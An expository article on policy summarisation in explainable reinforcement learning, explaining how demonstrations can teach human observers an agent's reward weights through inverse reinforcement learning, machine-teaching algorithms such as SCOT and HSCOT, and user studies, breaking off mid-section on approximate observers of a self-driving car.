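# Choosing informative demonstrations to explain an agent's decisions to a human observer

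## How an observer can infer a decision rule from behaviour

An artificial agent, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, can explain how it decides by showing a person, the observer, a few examples of its own behaviour, called demonstrations. The observer should then understand the agent's policy (its rule for which action to take in each situation) well enough to predict what it will do in situations where nobody has watched it yet. An engineer who certifies a delivery robot needs such predictions, and so does the owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how cluttered a room it will still clean. Researchers call the choice of examples policy summarisation and treat it as part of explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make agents that learn from reward and penalty understandable to people.

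Some methods pick examples by a rule of thumb, such as choosing the moments when a bad action would harm the agent's results most. Others model how the observer learns and look for the examples that would best teach such a learner. The second approach has a more developed theory, and one small scene is enough to introduce most of it.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that carries a package across a grid of squares. A patch of mud lies on the straight route, and the robot walks around it, which takes two more steps than going through. An observer may conclude that the robot's decision rule penalises mud. The observer can also infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two extra steps, but can't infer its exact size.

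### The agent's problem in symbols

The standard description of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (where the robot stands and whether it holds the package), a set of actions A (up, down, left, right, pick up, drop), a transition function T that gives the next state for each state and action, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

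A policy π assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy π* earns the largest total discounted reward. Following a policy from a starting point produces a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory shown to the observer. Lee and his co-authors group environments into domains. The maps in the delivery domain have mud in different places but share one reward function, so demonstrations on different maps are all evidence about the same reward.

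That reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′)

Here φ lists whether the robot crossed mud, whether it recharged its battery, and whether it took a step on one move from state s to state s′. The weights w are −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) points out that a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature may itself be a complicated function of the state. But the features also have to mean something to a human observer, and Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, limits the method to rewards that break down cleanly into separate, meaningful features.

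A weighted sum has one great convenience. The total reward of a trajectory depends only on how often each feature occurred along it. The vector of these totals, the feature counts, is

μ = E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ]

where φₜ is the feature vector at step t and E is the average over whatever chance there is in the environment. The total reward is then w · μ. On a short map without chance or discounting, the counts are a plain tally. Suppose the straight route takes five steps. Its counts for mud, recharging and steps are (1, 0, 5), and it earns −3 − 5 = −8. The detour has counts (0, 0, 7) and earns −7, so the robot takes the detour.

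### From behaviour back to reward

An observer who tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it, is solving an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gives algorithms for choosing one. IRL is usually used to help a machine learn an expert's reward function by watching the expert, but in explanation by demonstration a human infers the machine's reward function.

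The case for treating people as learners of this kind rests on cognitive science work, cited by Lee, in which people model one another as roughly maximising some reward and infer that reward from what they see. The assumption is still strong, because it requires the observer to know everything about the map, the possible moves and the relevant features except the weights, and to be able to plan a route once the weights are known. Some observers may instead use imitation learning, copying what they saw without inferring a reward, although Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found that participants whose reasoning resembled IRL predicted best.

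Even an observer who reasons perfectly cannot fully recover the reward function from behaviour. If every state and action earned the same reward, any behaviour in an endless task would be optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with everything the robot does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still treats such degenerate solutions as a problem that an algorithm must take special measures to exclude. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved which differences between reward functions cannot be detected even with unlimited data.

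One of these is potential shaping, which assigns every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for the states where the task ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along any complete route, the additions cancel except for the value at the start, so every route from that start gains or loses the same amount and the best route stays the best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same ambiguity for experts who act with some randomness and only tend towards the better actions. This matters little in the delivery domain, because a shaping term can rarely be written as a weighted sum of mud, recharging and steps.

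Doubling all three weights to −6, +7 and −2 doubles every route's reward but leaves the routes in the same order. No behaviour can therefore reveal whether the weight on mud is −3 or −6. It can reveal only the ratio of that weight to another, such as the weight on steps. The usual remedy is to fix the length of the weight vector at one, which also excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere. The robot's weights then become roughly −0.64, +0.74 and −0.21. With three features, all the candidates lie on the surface of a sphere, and each point there is one hypothesis about how the robot trades the features off.

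How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to use the answer for. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in use. An observer who wants to predict the robot's behaviour can ignore the scale of the rewards. But if one observer thinks mud is as bad as five extra steps and another thinks it is as bad as three, they will predict the same path in the scene above but different paths on a map where two mud patches lengthen the detour to four steps.

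### The one-patch demonstration worked through

The robot went round the mud, so the detour must earn at least as much as the straight route under the robot's own weights:

w · μ(detour) ≥ w · μ(straight)

Subtract one side from the other and only the difference in feature counts matters. That difference is (0, 0, 7) − (1, 0, 5) = (−1, 0, 2): one mud crossing fewer, two steps more. The length of the straight route has dropped out. Written out, the condition is

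−w_mud + 2·w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2·w_step

Steps have a negative weight, so the weight of mud must be at least as negative as that of two steps combined. The true weights satisfy this, since mud has a weight of −3 and two steps total −2.

The conclusion about mud depends on the condition that steps have a negative weight. Taken alone, the inequality also allows a robot with a weight of +1 on both steps and mud, because 1 ≤ 2. Such a robot would take extra steps, but the one in the demonstration made no needless moves on its way round. That gives another constraint, w_step ≤ 0, and the two together force the mud weight to zero or below. In a later paper, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) instead assume that the observer expects short paths from the outset. The difference is small here, but it determines how much of the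 conclusion comes from the demonstration and how much from the observer's prior assumptions.

In geometry, an inequality of this form is a half-space. Its boundary, w_mud = 2·w_step, is a plane through the centre of the sphere, so it cuts the sphere in half. Weights on one side would have sent the robot round the mud, and weights on the other would have sent it straight through. The constraint on steps also cuts the sphere in half, and the weights that satisfy both constraints form a wedge, shaped like the skin of an orange segment, that covers about 7 per cent of the surface. If the observer already assumed that steps are penalised, that assumption ruled out half the sphere before the robot moved, and the mud constraint removes about 85 per cent of the rest.

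The wedge extends from weights that make mud exactly as bad as two steps to weights that penalise mud but not steps. It includes every possible weight for recharging because the map had no charging station. Lee and colleagues use the remaining area as a measure of information, since a smaller area contains fewer hypotheses.

The surviving region is the behaviour equivalence class (BEC) of the demonstration, the set of reward weights under which the demonstration is optimal. The general definition compares the action the agent took with every other action it could have taken:

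BEC(ξ | π) = { w : w · (μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) ≥ 0 for every (s, a) in ξ and every action b }

Here μ^(s,b) stands for the feature counts that follow if the agent takes action b in state s and then returns to its usual policy. The BEC of a whole policy comes from imposing the same inequalities at every state, not only those the demonstration visits. A single demonstration imposes fewer inequalities, so its BEC is at least as large as the policy's and usually larger.

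How much a demonstration reveals about an agent's decision rule can depend on where the agent starts. Brown and Niekum describe a grid of six squares, one grey and the rest white, with a weight for each colour. The full policy implies that both weights are negative and that grey is bad enough to be worth avoiding. A demonstration from an unhelpful starting square shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two weights could be equal. A single trajectory from the top right corner would have revealed as much about the weights as the full policy.

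### The path the observer has in mind

The inequality for mud came from comparing the detour with the straight route. Nothing in the demonstration forces an observer to make that comparison. The robot's seven steps support different conclusions when set against different alternatives:

| Path the observer compares with the detour | Difference in counts (mud, recharging, steps) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
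| Straight through the mud, 5 steps | (−1, 0, +2) | w_mud ≤ 2·w_step |
| Through the mud with two needless steps, 7 steps | (−1, 0, 0) | w_mud ≤ 0 |
| Round the mud with two needless steps, 9 steps | (0, 0, −2) | w_step ≤ 0 |

The information in a demonstration depends on both the path the agent took and the counterfactual trajectory, which is the path it could have taken but did not. For example, when a robot goes around mud, an observer who never notices the shorter path through it learns that the robot does not waste steps, but learns nothing about how the robot treats mud.

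Research on how people explain things to each other reached a similar conclusion. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and listed first the finding that explanations are contrastive. People tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another. Researchers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil, which speakers often leave unsaid. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

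Miller reports an objection by Van Bouwel and Weber that not all explanation is contrastive. They argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The objection matters little here, because an observer who expected the robot to go straight and saw it turn aside has a contrastive question. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies contrastive explanation to automated planning, where an explanation has to show that the chosen plan is at least as good as any alternative the user might have thought of.

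Standard IRL generates alternatives by going through the demonstration state by state, changing one action at a time and letting the agent behave optimally from then on, as the definition of the BEC shows. This is quick to compute, and in the one-patch scene the alternatives happen to include the straight route. Lee and colleagues doubt that people think this way, because people are unlikely to check every alternative at every square, and the paths they do imagine tend to follow from some coherent idea of the robot's goals. The 2022 paper therefore generates counterfactuals from the observer's own beliefs.

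### Choosing examples for a known kind of learner

Machine teaching is the general theory of how to choose among demonstrations that differ in how much they reveal. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) introduce it in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* with a learner who must find a threshold between 0 and 1. Points below the threshold are negative and points above it are positive. To place the threshold within 0.001 from random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000. A learner who can choose which points to ask about can halve the interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

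The teacher's task is an optimisation problem with the learner's own learning process inside it:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the set of examples, θ̂ is what the learner concludes from them, the risk measures how far that conclusion falls short of the target, and η is the weight on the teaching cost. Alternatively, the teacher can fix a budget and minimise the risk within it. The teacher already knows the target but needs examples to convey it, just as a geologist who cannot transfer a sense of rock types directly to a student has to choose which rocks to show.

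Brown and Niekum put IRL in the place of the learner. Their teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations D such that

w* · (μ_π* − μ_π̂) ≤ ε

where w* are the true weights and π̂ is the policy that is optimal under the weights the learner inferred from D. The left side is the reward lost by acting on the learner's understanding instead of the teacher's. They do not require the learner to find w* itself, and could not sensibly do so, given that infinitely many reward functions fit any optimal policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, use the budgeted form: out of all sets of k examples, choose the one from which the learner reconstructs a policy most similar to the agent's. The framing remains in use, for example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), which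 selects states and actions with a probabilistic model of the user's beliefs.

All of these formulations need a correct model of the learner, and Zhu and colleagues show that even a small error in that model can lead the learner to the wrong answer. One point on a line through the origin is enough to teach its slope to a learner who fits by ordinary least squares. If the learner uses ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero, the same point teaches a slope that is too small, and the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate. Lage and colleagues found a similar effect with policies. In simulations of a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and an HIV treatment task, examples chosen for one type of learner usually worked less well for another type, and sometimes much less well. A human observer's learning method is not specified in advance, so researchers have to test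 experimentally whether a set of demonstrations works.

### Measuring what the observer has understood

Lee tested understanding by asking people to predict the agent's behaviour. Asking them to state the weights would be the most direct test, but Lee decided against it because human reasoning about rewards is probably approximate. Participants see demonstrations, then mark the path they think the agent will take on a new map. In the 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues told participants which features mattered but not their weights, and replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes and colours so that participants could not rely on prior opinions about them. Each domain ended with six new maps, two easy, two medium and two hard. An answer scored one if the path was optimal and zero otherwise.

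Scoring predictions as right or wrong gives a near miss the same score as a large error. Lee and colleagues therefore used regret in their 2024 experiment. Regret is the reward of the optimal trajectory minus the reward of the trajectory the observer predicted, both calculated with the agent's true weights. On the one-patch map, an observer who predicts the straight route has a regret of −7 − (−8) = 1. An observer who predicts the detour but adds two unnecessary steps has a regret of 2. If the weight vector is scaled to length one, these regrets become about 0.21 and 0.42.

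Of these two observers, the one with the smaller regret has missed the point about mud entirely, while the one with the larger regret may have understood it and planned badly. This can happen because regret measures how much value, in the agent's terms, would be lost by acting on a mistaken prediction, rather than how large the misunderstanding behind it is. Prediction accuracy and regret can also give different results on the same data. Lage and colleagues recorded both the share of actions predicted correctly in unseen states and the difference in value between the true and the reconstructed policy. In the HIV task, one simulated learner got many actions wrong but lost little value.

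A correct prediction is also limited evidence of what an observer has learned. Every observer whose weights lie in the wedge will predict the detour on the one-patch map, even one who believes the robot would travel twenty steps to keep its wheels clean. Only a map on which the remaining hypotheses lead to different paths can distinguish these observers.

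## The smallest set of demonstrations for a perfect learner, and its trial on people

The one-patch scene leaves a wedge of possible reward weights, which demonstrations on other maps would narrow. How many demonstrations the observer needs depends on which ones the agent shows. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave the first algorithm for choosing them. It extended earlier work on optimal teaching, in which the teacher picks labelled examples for classification, to tasks that take a series of decisions. The learner is a computer program that performs IRL. It turns each step of a demonstration into inequalities on the weights, as in the mud scene, and keeps all the weights that satisfy every inequality.

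### Measuring what is left by random sampling

Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of the weights that are still possible. They draw N random weight vectors from a box in which every weight lies between two fixed limits, and compute the share that satisfies all the inequalities so far:

V(D) = (number of sampled vectors that satisfy every inequality from D) / N

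With the two inequalities from the one-patch scene, about one sample in sixteen would survive.

The algorithm then builds the set D greedily, one demonstration at a time. It considers every starting point, lets the agent act optimally from each one, and adds the demonstration that leaves the smallest share. It stops when the share falls below a threshold ε. Checking every combination of demonstrations would give a better set but take far too long.

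In one test task, the agent has to reach a star, and crossing dark grey ground carries a much larger penalty than crossing light grey. The algorithm picked a single demonstration, which starts where a short dark route and a long light route are about equally good. If the agent takes the long route even from there, the penalty for dark ground must be very large. In another task, with two equally valuable goals, one demonstration was not enough, because an agent that walks to one goal might be avoiding the other. A learner given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

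People rarely find such starting points unaided. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to teach these tasks to an imaginary robot by choosing where its demonstrations should start. Of the 40 who received no advice, 5 chose an optimal set. The other 40 read that a path is most informative when the alternatives to it are also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The advice lowered the average remaining uncertainty in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only in the task where dark ground carried a penalty. In that task, the average was 0.54 without advice and 0.30 with it. The algorithm's choice would have brought it to 0.0006.

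### Where volume misleads

Brown and Niekum found several faults in this method. One is that the threshold ε limits the volume of the remaining weights, and that volume has no fixed relation to how well the learner will act. The algorithm stops before the learner can act well if ε is too high, and never stops if ε is too low.

Volume also becomes intractable to compute exactly when there are many features, and random sampling becomes unreliable. For example, if 20 independent inequalities each halve the space, only about one sample in a million satisfies them all, so an estimate from 100,000 samples will usually be zero.

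The third fault appears when two actions are equally good. Suppose the delivery robot faces two patches of mud in a row, and the way round takes six extra steps. Two mud crossings cost 6 and so do six steps, so the robot may go either way. If it demonstrates the detour, the observer learns that w_mud ≤ 3·w_step. If it also demonstrates the straight route from the same square, the observer learns that w_mud ≥ 3·w_step. Together the two demonstrations give

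w_mud = 3·w_step

This equation describes a flat sheet in the space of weights, and a sheet has no volume. The algorithm therefore stops with an uncertainty of zero, although the observer still knows nothing about the weight on recharging. The greedy rule even favours such pairs, because no other demonstration reduces the volume as much. Brown and Niekum give an example grid on which the algorithm stops this way without showing what the agent does from one corner.

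### Covering a list of inequalities

Brown and Niekum replaced the volume with a checklist. An agent's full policy implies a finite list of inequalities on the weights. Once a set of demonstrations has produced every inequality on the list, further demonstrations of the same policy add nothing. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

1. Compute the agent's optimal policy and, for every state and action, the feature counts that follow.
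2. At every state, compare the optimal action with each alternative. The resulting inequalities define the BEC of the policy, the set of weights under which it is optimal.
3. Delete the redundant inequalities, which the others already imply. To test an inequality, the algorithm sets it aside and uses linear programming to look for weights that satisfy all the others but violate this one. If no such weights exist, it is redundant.
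4. Generate a candidate demonstration from every starting state and record which inequalities on the list it produces.
5. Pick the candidate that produces the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

The last step is an instance of set cover, the standard computer science problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item on a list. The agent's policy is optimal under any weights that satisfy the full list, so a learner who adopts such weights loses nothing by acting on them. The exception is weights exactly on a boundary, where a tie could lead the learner to an action the agent would avoid.

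The white-and-grey grid shows how this works. It has two rows of three squares. The task ends in the top left corner, the top middle square is grey, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the top right corner, the agent could cross the grey square and finish in two moves, but it goes round by the bottom row in four. If a white square has weight w₀ and the grey one w₁, that choice implies

w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

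Cancel the terms that appear on both sides and divide by γ, and this becomes

(1 + γ² + γ³)·w₀ ≥ w₁, or w₁ ≤ 2.539·w₀

The policy also implies that w₀ ≤ 0, since an agent that gained from white squares would stay on them instead of finishing. All the other inequalities follow from these two, so the list has two entries.

A demonstration that starts below the grey square, where the two routes to the corner are equally long, produces just one of the two entries, w₀ ≤ 0. It also shows that w₁ ≤ w₀, but that inequality is not on the list because the two entries already imply it. A demonstration from the top right corner produces both entries, so SCOT picks it and stops.

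SCOT would give no credit to a demonstration that implied w₁ ≤ 2.5·w₀, because that is slightly weaker than the inequality on the checklist, even though it would be almost as informative to the learner. This doesn't matter if the agent can show the whole set, but it can matter if the observer has time for only two or three demonstrations.

### How close greedy choice comes to the best set

Greedy choice does not always find the smallest set. If the teacher may show exactly k demonstrations, greedy choice covers at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best k would cover. Cakmak and Lopes use this result to show that k greedily chosen demonstrations remove at least 63 per cent of the volume that the best k would remove. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is within the same factor of the minimum number of demonstrations, but the factor does not apply to that problem.

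The guarantee is weaker when the teacher has to cover the whole list. For n inequalities, greedy choice may need up to 1 + ln n times the minimum number of demonstrations, which is about 4.4 times the minimum when n is 30.

The factor of 0.63 cannot apply to the number of demonstrations in set cover generally, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a list has 30 inequalities, and demonstrations A and B each produce a different 15 of them. Four other demonstrations produce 16, 8, 4 and 2 inequalities without overlapping, and each shares half of its inequalities with A and half with B. Greedy choice starts with the demonstration that produces 16. A and B would then add only 7 each, so it takes the one that produces 8, and it continues like this until it has used all four. A and B would have been enough, and a factor of 0.63 would have allowed at most three demonstrations.

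### Simulated learners

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state. A simulated learner inferred the weights from the demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum recorded how often its policy chose a wrong action and how much reward it lost.

| Method | Demonstrations | Wrong actions | Reward lost | Computing time (seconds) |
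|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 19% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10% | 0.015 | 0 |

The volume method did worse than random choice, mainly because it stopped too soon. Comparing SCOT with random choice is a better test of the value of choosing well, since both used about 17 demonstrations. The share of wrong actions was 10 per cent with random choice and below 1 per cent with SCOT. Without step 3, the set was almost four times as large and taught the learner hardly anything more.

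This learner treats the demonstrations as if they had come up by chance. A learner can infer more if it takes into account that a teacher selected them, because a teacher with different weights would have selected different ones. Brown and Niekum also built a learner of this kind, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned faster than a standard one from the same demonstrations. Human observers who know they are being taught may make similar inferences, and SCOT does not allow for this.

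### Adapting the demonstrations to people

SCOT's ideal learner draws every possible conclusion from a demonstration at once and never needs to see it twice. Lee, Admoni and Simmons, in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested SCOT's demonstrations on people. They suspected that demonstrations ruling out more weights also take more effort to understand, so they designed a more gradual sequence that leads up to SCOT's demonstrations.

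The delivery robot earned a reward of 26 for delivering the package, lost 3 for each mud crossing and 1 for each step, and could quit at any time. Because it could quit, each delivery also revealed something about the size of the delivery reward. A robot that takes ten steps to deliver a package shows that the delivery is worth at least ten steps to it.

This domain allows 25,600 demonstrations. Lee and colleagues ranked them by the area of each one's BEC, counting a smaller area as more information. They divided the ranking into six groups with k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar values. They drew from every other group to get demonstrations with low, medium and high information and to avoid consecutive ones with almost the same area. The sequence runs from low to high and ends with the SCOT demonstrations. Educators call this kind of gradual support scaffolding.

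Among the candidates from a group, the algorithm also favoured maps that looked most like the neighbouring map in the sequence. For example, two maps might differ only by one mud patch that makes the robot turn aside, so the observer can see what caused the change. Of the most similar maps, it then chose the one with the least clutter, which in the delivery domain meant the fewest mud patches.

Lee and colleagues used the same area to rate the difficulty of test questions. The fewer weights that would send the robot along a path, the more precisely an observer must know the weights to predict it.

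### The two studies of 2021

Lee and colleagues recruited 162 people online and assigned 18 to each of nine conditions, three in the first study and six in the second. Everyone worked through three domains: the delivery domain, one where the agent could choose between two goals of different value, and one where it could pick up a skateboard that lowered the penalty for every later step. In each domain, participants watched videos of the agent and then took the same kind of test as in the 2022 experiment, with two easy, two medium and two hard maps.

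The area of the BEC worked well as a measure of test difficulty. Across both studies, participants found the optimal path on 89 per cent of the easy maps, 68 per cent of the medium ones and 36 per cent of the hard ones, and they were less confident on harder maps. Lee later noted in his thesis that this measure assigns a map the same difficulty for every observer, although a map that is hard for a novice may be easy for an expert.

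Area was much less successful as a measure of how much a demonstration teaches. The 54 participants in the first study saw demonstrations with low, medium or maximum information, and SCOT chose the maximum-information ones. Everyone saw two demonstrations in the delivery and skateboard domains and three in the two-goal domain. Participants who saw SCOT's demonstrations predicted 61 per cent of the paths correctly, compared with 65 per cent for medium information and 67 per cent for low.

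These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), so the study does not show that SCOT's demonstrations teach people less. But it found no sign of the advantage the theory predicts. Participants even tended to rate demonstrations as less informative when they contained more information by the area measure (correlation −0.28). With 18 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also lacked a control group that saw no demonstrations, so it cannot show how much people learned from any of the three sets.

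The 108 participants in the second study saw five demonstrations in each domain. A third of them saw the scaffolded sequence, a third saw it in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative demonstrations. Half of each group saw similar, uncluttered maps, and the other half saw dissimilar, cluttered ones.

Scaffolding had no overall effect (p = 0.98). Participants averaged 64 per cent across the three levels of difficulty, both with the scaffolded sequence and with high-information demonstrations alone. They did about as well with the reversed sequence as with the scaffolded one, so putting the easy examples first seems to have made little difference.

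On the hard maps, participants who had seen only high-information demonstrations got 46 per cent correct, against 34 per cent for those who had seen the scaffolded sequence (p = 0.05). The high-information group did slightly worse on easy maps (85 against 89 per cent) and medium ones (62 against 69 per cent), but those differences were not significant. Its advantage on hard maps may have come from copying what participants had just seen rather than from a better grasp of the weights, because high-information demonstrations and hard test maps both have small BEC areas and tend to look alike. Some participants' comments described matching patterns.

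The choice of visuals had a clearer effect. Similar, uncluttered maps raised the score on hard tests from 31 to 45 per cent (p < 0.001) but made no significant difference on easy or medium ones. The gain might be smaller in practice, because Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the comparison group cluttered, dissimilar maps. They also varied clutter and similarity together, so their effects can't be separated.

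Participants who saw the simpler maps also reported more mental effort and more puzzlement. They could not replay earlier videos, and some mistook two nearly identical maps for the same one and wondered why the agent had behaved differently. Lee and colleagues let participants in later studies replay earlier demonstrations.

Both effects on hard maps came largely from the skateboard domain, the only one where Lee found a significant difference when he reanalysed the data for his thesis. There, people got 61 per cent correct with high-information demonstrations alone, against 39 per cent with scaffolding, and 62 per cent correct with simpler visuals, against 33 per cent with more complex ones. The overall averages imply gaps of only about seven percentage points in the other two domains. The benefit of simpler visuals and the drawback of scaffolding are therefore less general than the original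 results suggest.

### Why the area misjudged what people learn

Part of the problem is that any single inequality halves the sphere, so a demonstration that tightly limits the weight of mud can have the same area as one that shows only that steps are penalized. A SCOT demonstration that contributes one very precise inequality can therefore have a large area, and if it came early, it could make later demonstrations redundant. For this reason, Lee and colleagues placed SCOT's demonstrations at the end of the sequence instead of sorting them by area with the rest.

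Demonstrations in which the robot quits at once show the same problem. People in pilot tests found them difficult, even though they often produce a single inequality and so, measured by area, contain little information and should be easy to understand. To see why the robot quits, an observer has to work out its best route and then compare the cost of that route with the reward for delivering. Lee suspects that people look for the best way to complete a task before they ask whether it is worth completing. He removed the option to quit from the later experiments.

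The area also does not depend on what the observer already knows, so the algorithm rates a second showing of the same demonstration as highly as the first. To reduce such problems, Lee and colleagues screened the algorithm's proposals and used three selected sets for each condition. The studies therefore do not show how well its unscreened output would teach.

Even with the screening, no condition averaged above 50 per cent on the hard maps, although five demonstrations should have given an ideal learner all the available information. Lee and colleagues suggest that people reason approximately and may miss distinctions that only an exact calculation of the rewards would reveal. Another possible cause is that SCOT relies on the one-action alternatives of standard IRL, which people may never think of.

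### Several environments and several kinds of feedback

SCOT was designed for a single environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a learner unprepared for another. If a second environment offers a trade-off between features that never arises in the first, some incorrect weights will fit everything the learner could observe in the first but give wrong answers in the second. The one-patch map is a simple example because it has no charging station.

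Lee and colleagues had already pooled the inequalities from all the maps in a domain before they ran SCOT. Larian and colleagues add a separate step for choosing the maps. Their algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT), first greedily selects a small group of environments that can together produce every inequality on the list. It then greedily selects feedback within those environments.

In this setting, a person can teach a machine in four ways: by demonstrating the task, by saying which of two trajectories is better, by correcting the machine's trajectory, or by stopping the machine partway. All four give inequalities of the same form, in which the preferred trajectory earns at least as much reward as the other. On a small test map, a single demonstration greatly narrowed the possible reward weights, because each step in it rules out several alternatives. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow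 them nearly as much. With unlimited feedback, however, comparisons leave the least uncertainty, because they can also rank two poor trajectories against each other, while a demonstration of optimal behaviour shows only that both are worse than the best.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two families of 50 grid maps, one family with lava to avoid, and held back ten maps from each to test the learner. In the family without lava, a simulated learner taught by HSCOT had no regret on the held-back maps, whichever kind of feedback it received. In the lava family, its regret was close to zero. A learner that received the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen maps did worse in both families. With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 maps in the family without lava and 5.5 in the lava family, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random choice. Emergency stops were the least efficient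 kind of feedback and required 12 lava maps.

Random choice is a weak baseline for such an algorithm. Larian and colleagues did not report a test against ordinary greedy selection from all the maps at once, which would have shown whether the separate step for choosing environments helps. They also tested only simulated learners, so the difficulties that people had in 2021 did not arise. Their analysis of comparisons may still be useful to an agent that explains itself to a person, because when the agent shows two paths and indicates which one it prefers, the observer no longer has to guess what the alternative was.

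## Driving examples chosen for an observer who reasons approximately

Unlike SCOT's ideal learner, people often can't tell the best possible path from one that is almost as good, partly because they see the path on a screen without knowing its exact coordinates. Several years before Lee's experiments, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose examples for observers who infer an agent's reward weights only approximately. Their agent is a simulated self-driving car, and the observer is a future passenger. A passenger who doesn't know the car's driving style may be frightened when it brakes sharply to merge behind another vehicle instead of speeding up to merge in front.

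Huang (2019) estimates in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a dissertation that extends this work, that passengers could need hours or even days of riding in the car to learn its driving style. A short training phase, probably in a simulator, could replace most of that time if it showed them the right situations.

### Why an empty road teaches nothing

In each simulated situation, the car starts in the middle of three lanes with one other vehicle nearby. The car's goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive straight. Huang and colleagues varied the goal and the other vehicle's lane, distance and speed, which gave 21,216 situations. The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal.

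On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. Neither has to give up speed for safety, so an observer can't tell them apart. This is the usual case. In 14,144 of the situations, exactly two thirds, the car can reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. The rest fall into three classes, each with two possible strategies:

| Class | Situations | One strategy | The opposite strategy |
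|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, with a vehicle in the right lane | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front | Slow down and merge behind |
| Braking, with a vehicle ahead | 1,768 | Stay behind it | Change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating, with a vehicle close behind | 1,768 | Change lanes | Speed up |

In a tight merge, the car can't keep its distance, hold its speed and reach the right lane quickly at the same time. If it cuts in front of another car, the observer learns that it accepts a smaller gap to avoid slowing down, which makes the more cautious reward weights less plausible.

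### A family of approximate observers

Huang and colleagues describe the observer's beliefs as probabilities over candidate weights w. After the observer has seen the paths ξ₁ to ξₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

P(w) is the observer's belief about the car's weights w before the first example. P(ξ | w) is the probability the observer assigns to the path ξ if the weights are w. On an empty road, this probability is nearly the same for every candidate w, so the example barely changes the observer's beliefs.

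The models differ only in P(ξ | w). An observer who performs exact inference, as Cakmak and Lopes assumed, sets it to 1 if no other path would earn more under w, and to 0 otherwise. For this observer, the algorithm picked a single driving example and stopped, because every wrong candidate would have produced a different path from the car's in that situation, and an exact observer can rule out a candidate based on even a slight difference.

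An approximate observer instead asks how far the observed path is from ξʷ, the path the car would have taken with weights w. If d is that distance, it can affect the observer's beliefs in two ways:

- Deterministic effect: P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise. The observer rules out a candidate only if its path is clearly different.
- Probabilistic effect: P(ξ | w) ∝ e^(−λd). The observer never rules out a candidate completely, but finds it less likely the further its path is from the observed one.

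Huang and colleagues combine each effect with three measures of distance:

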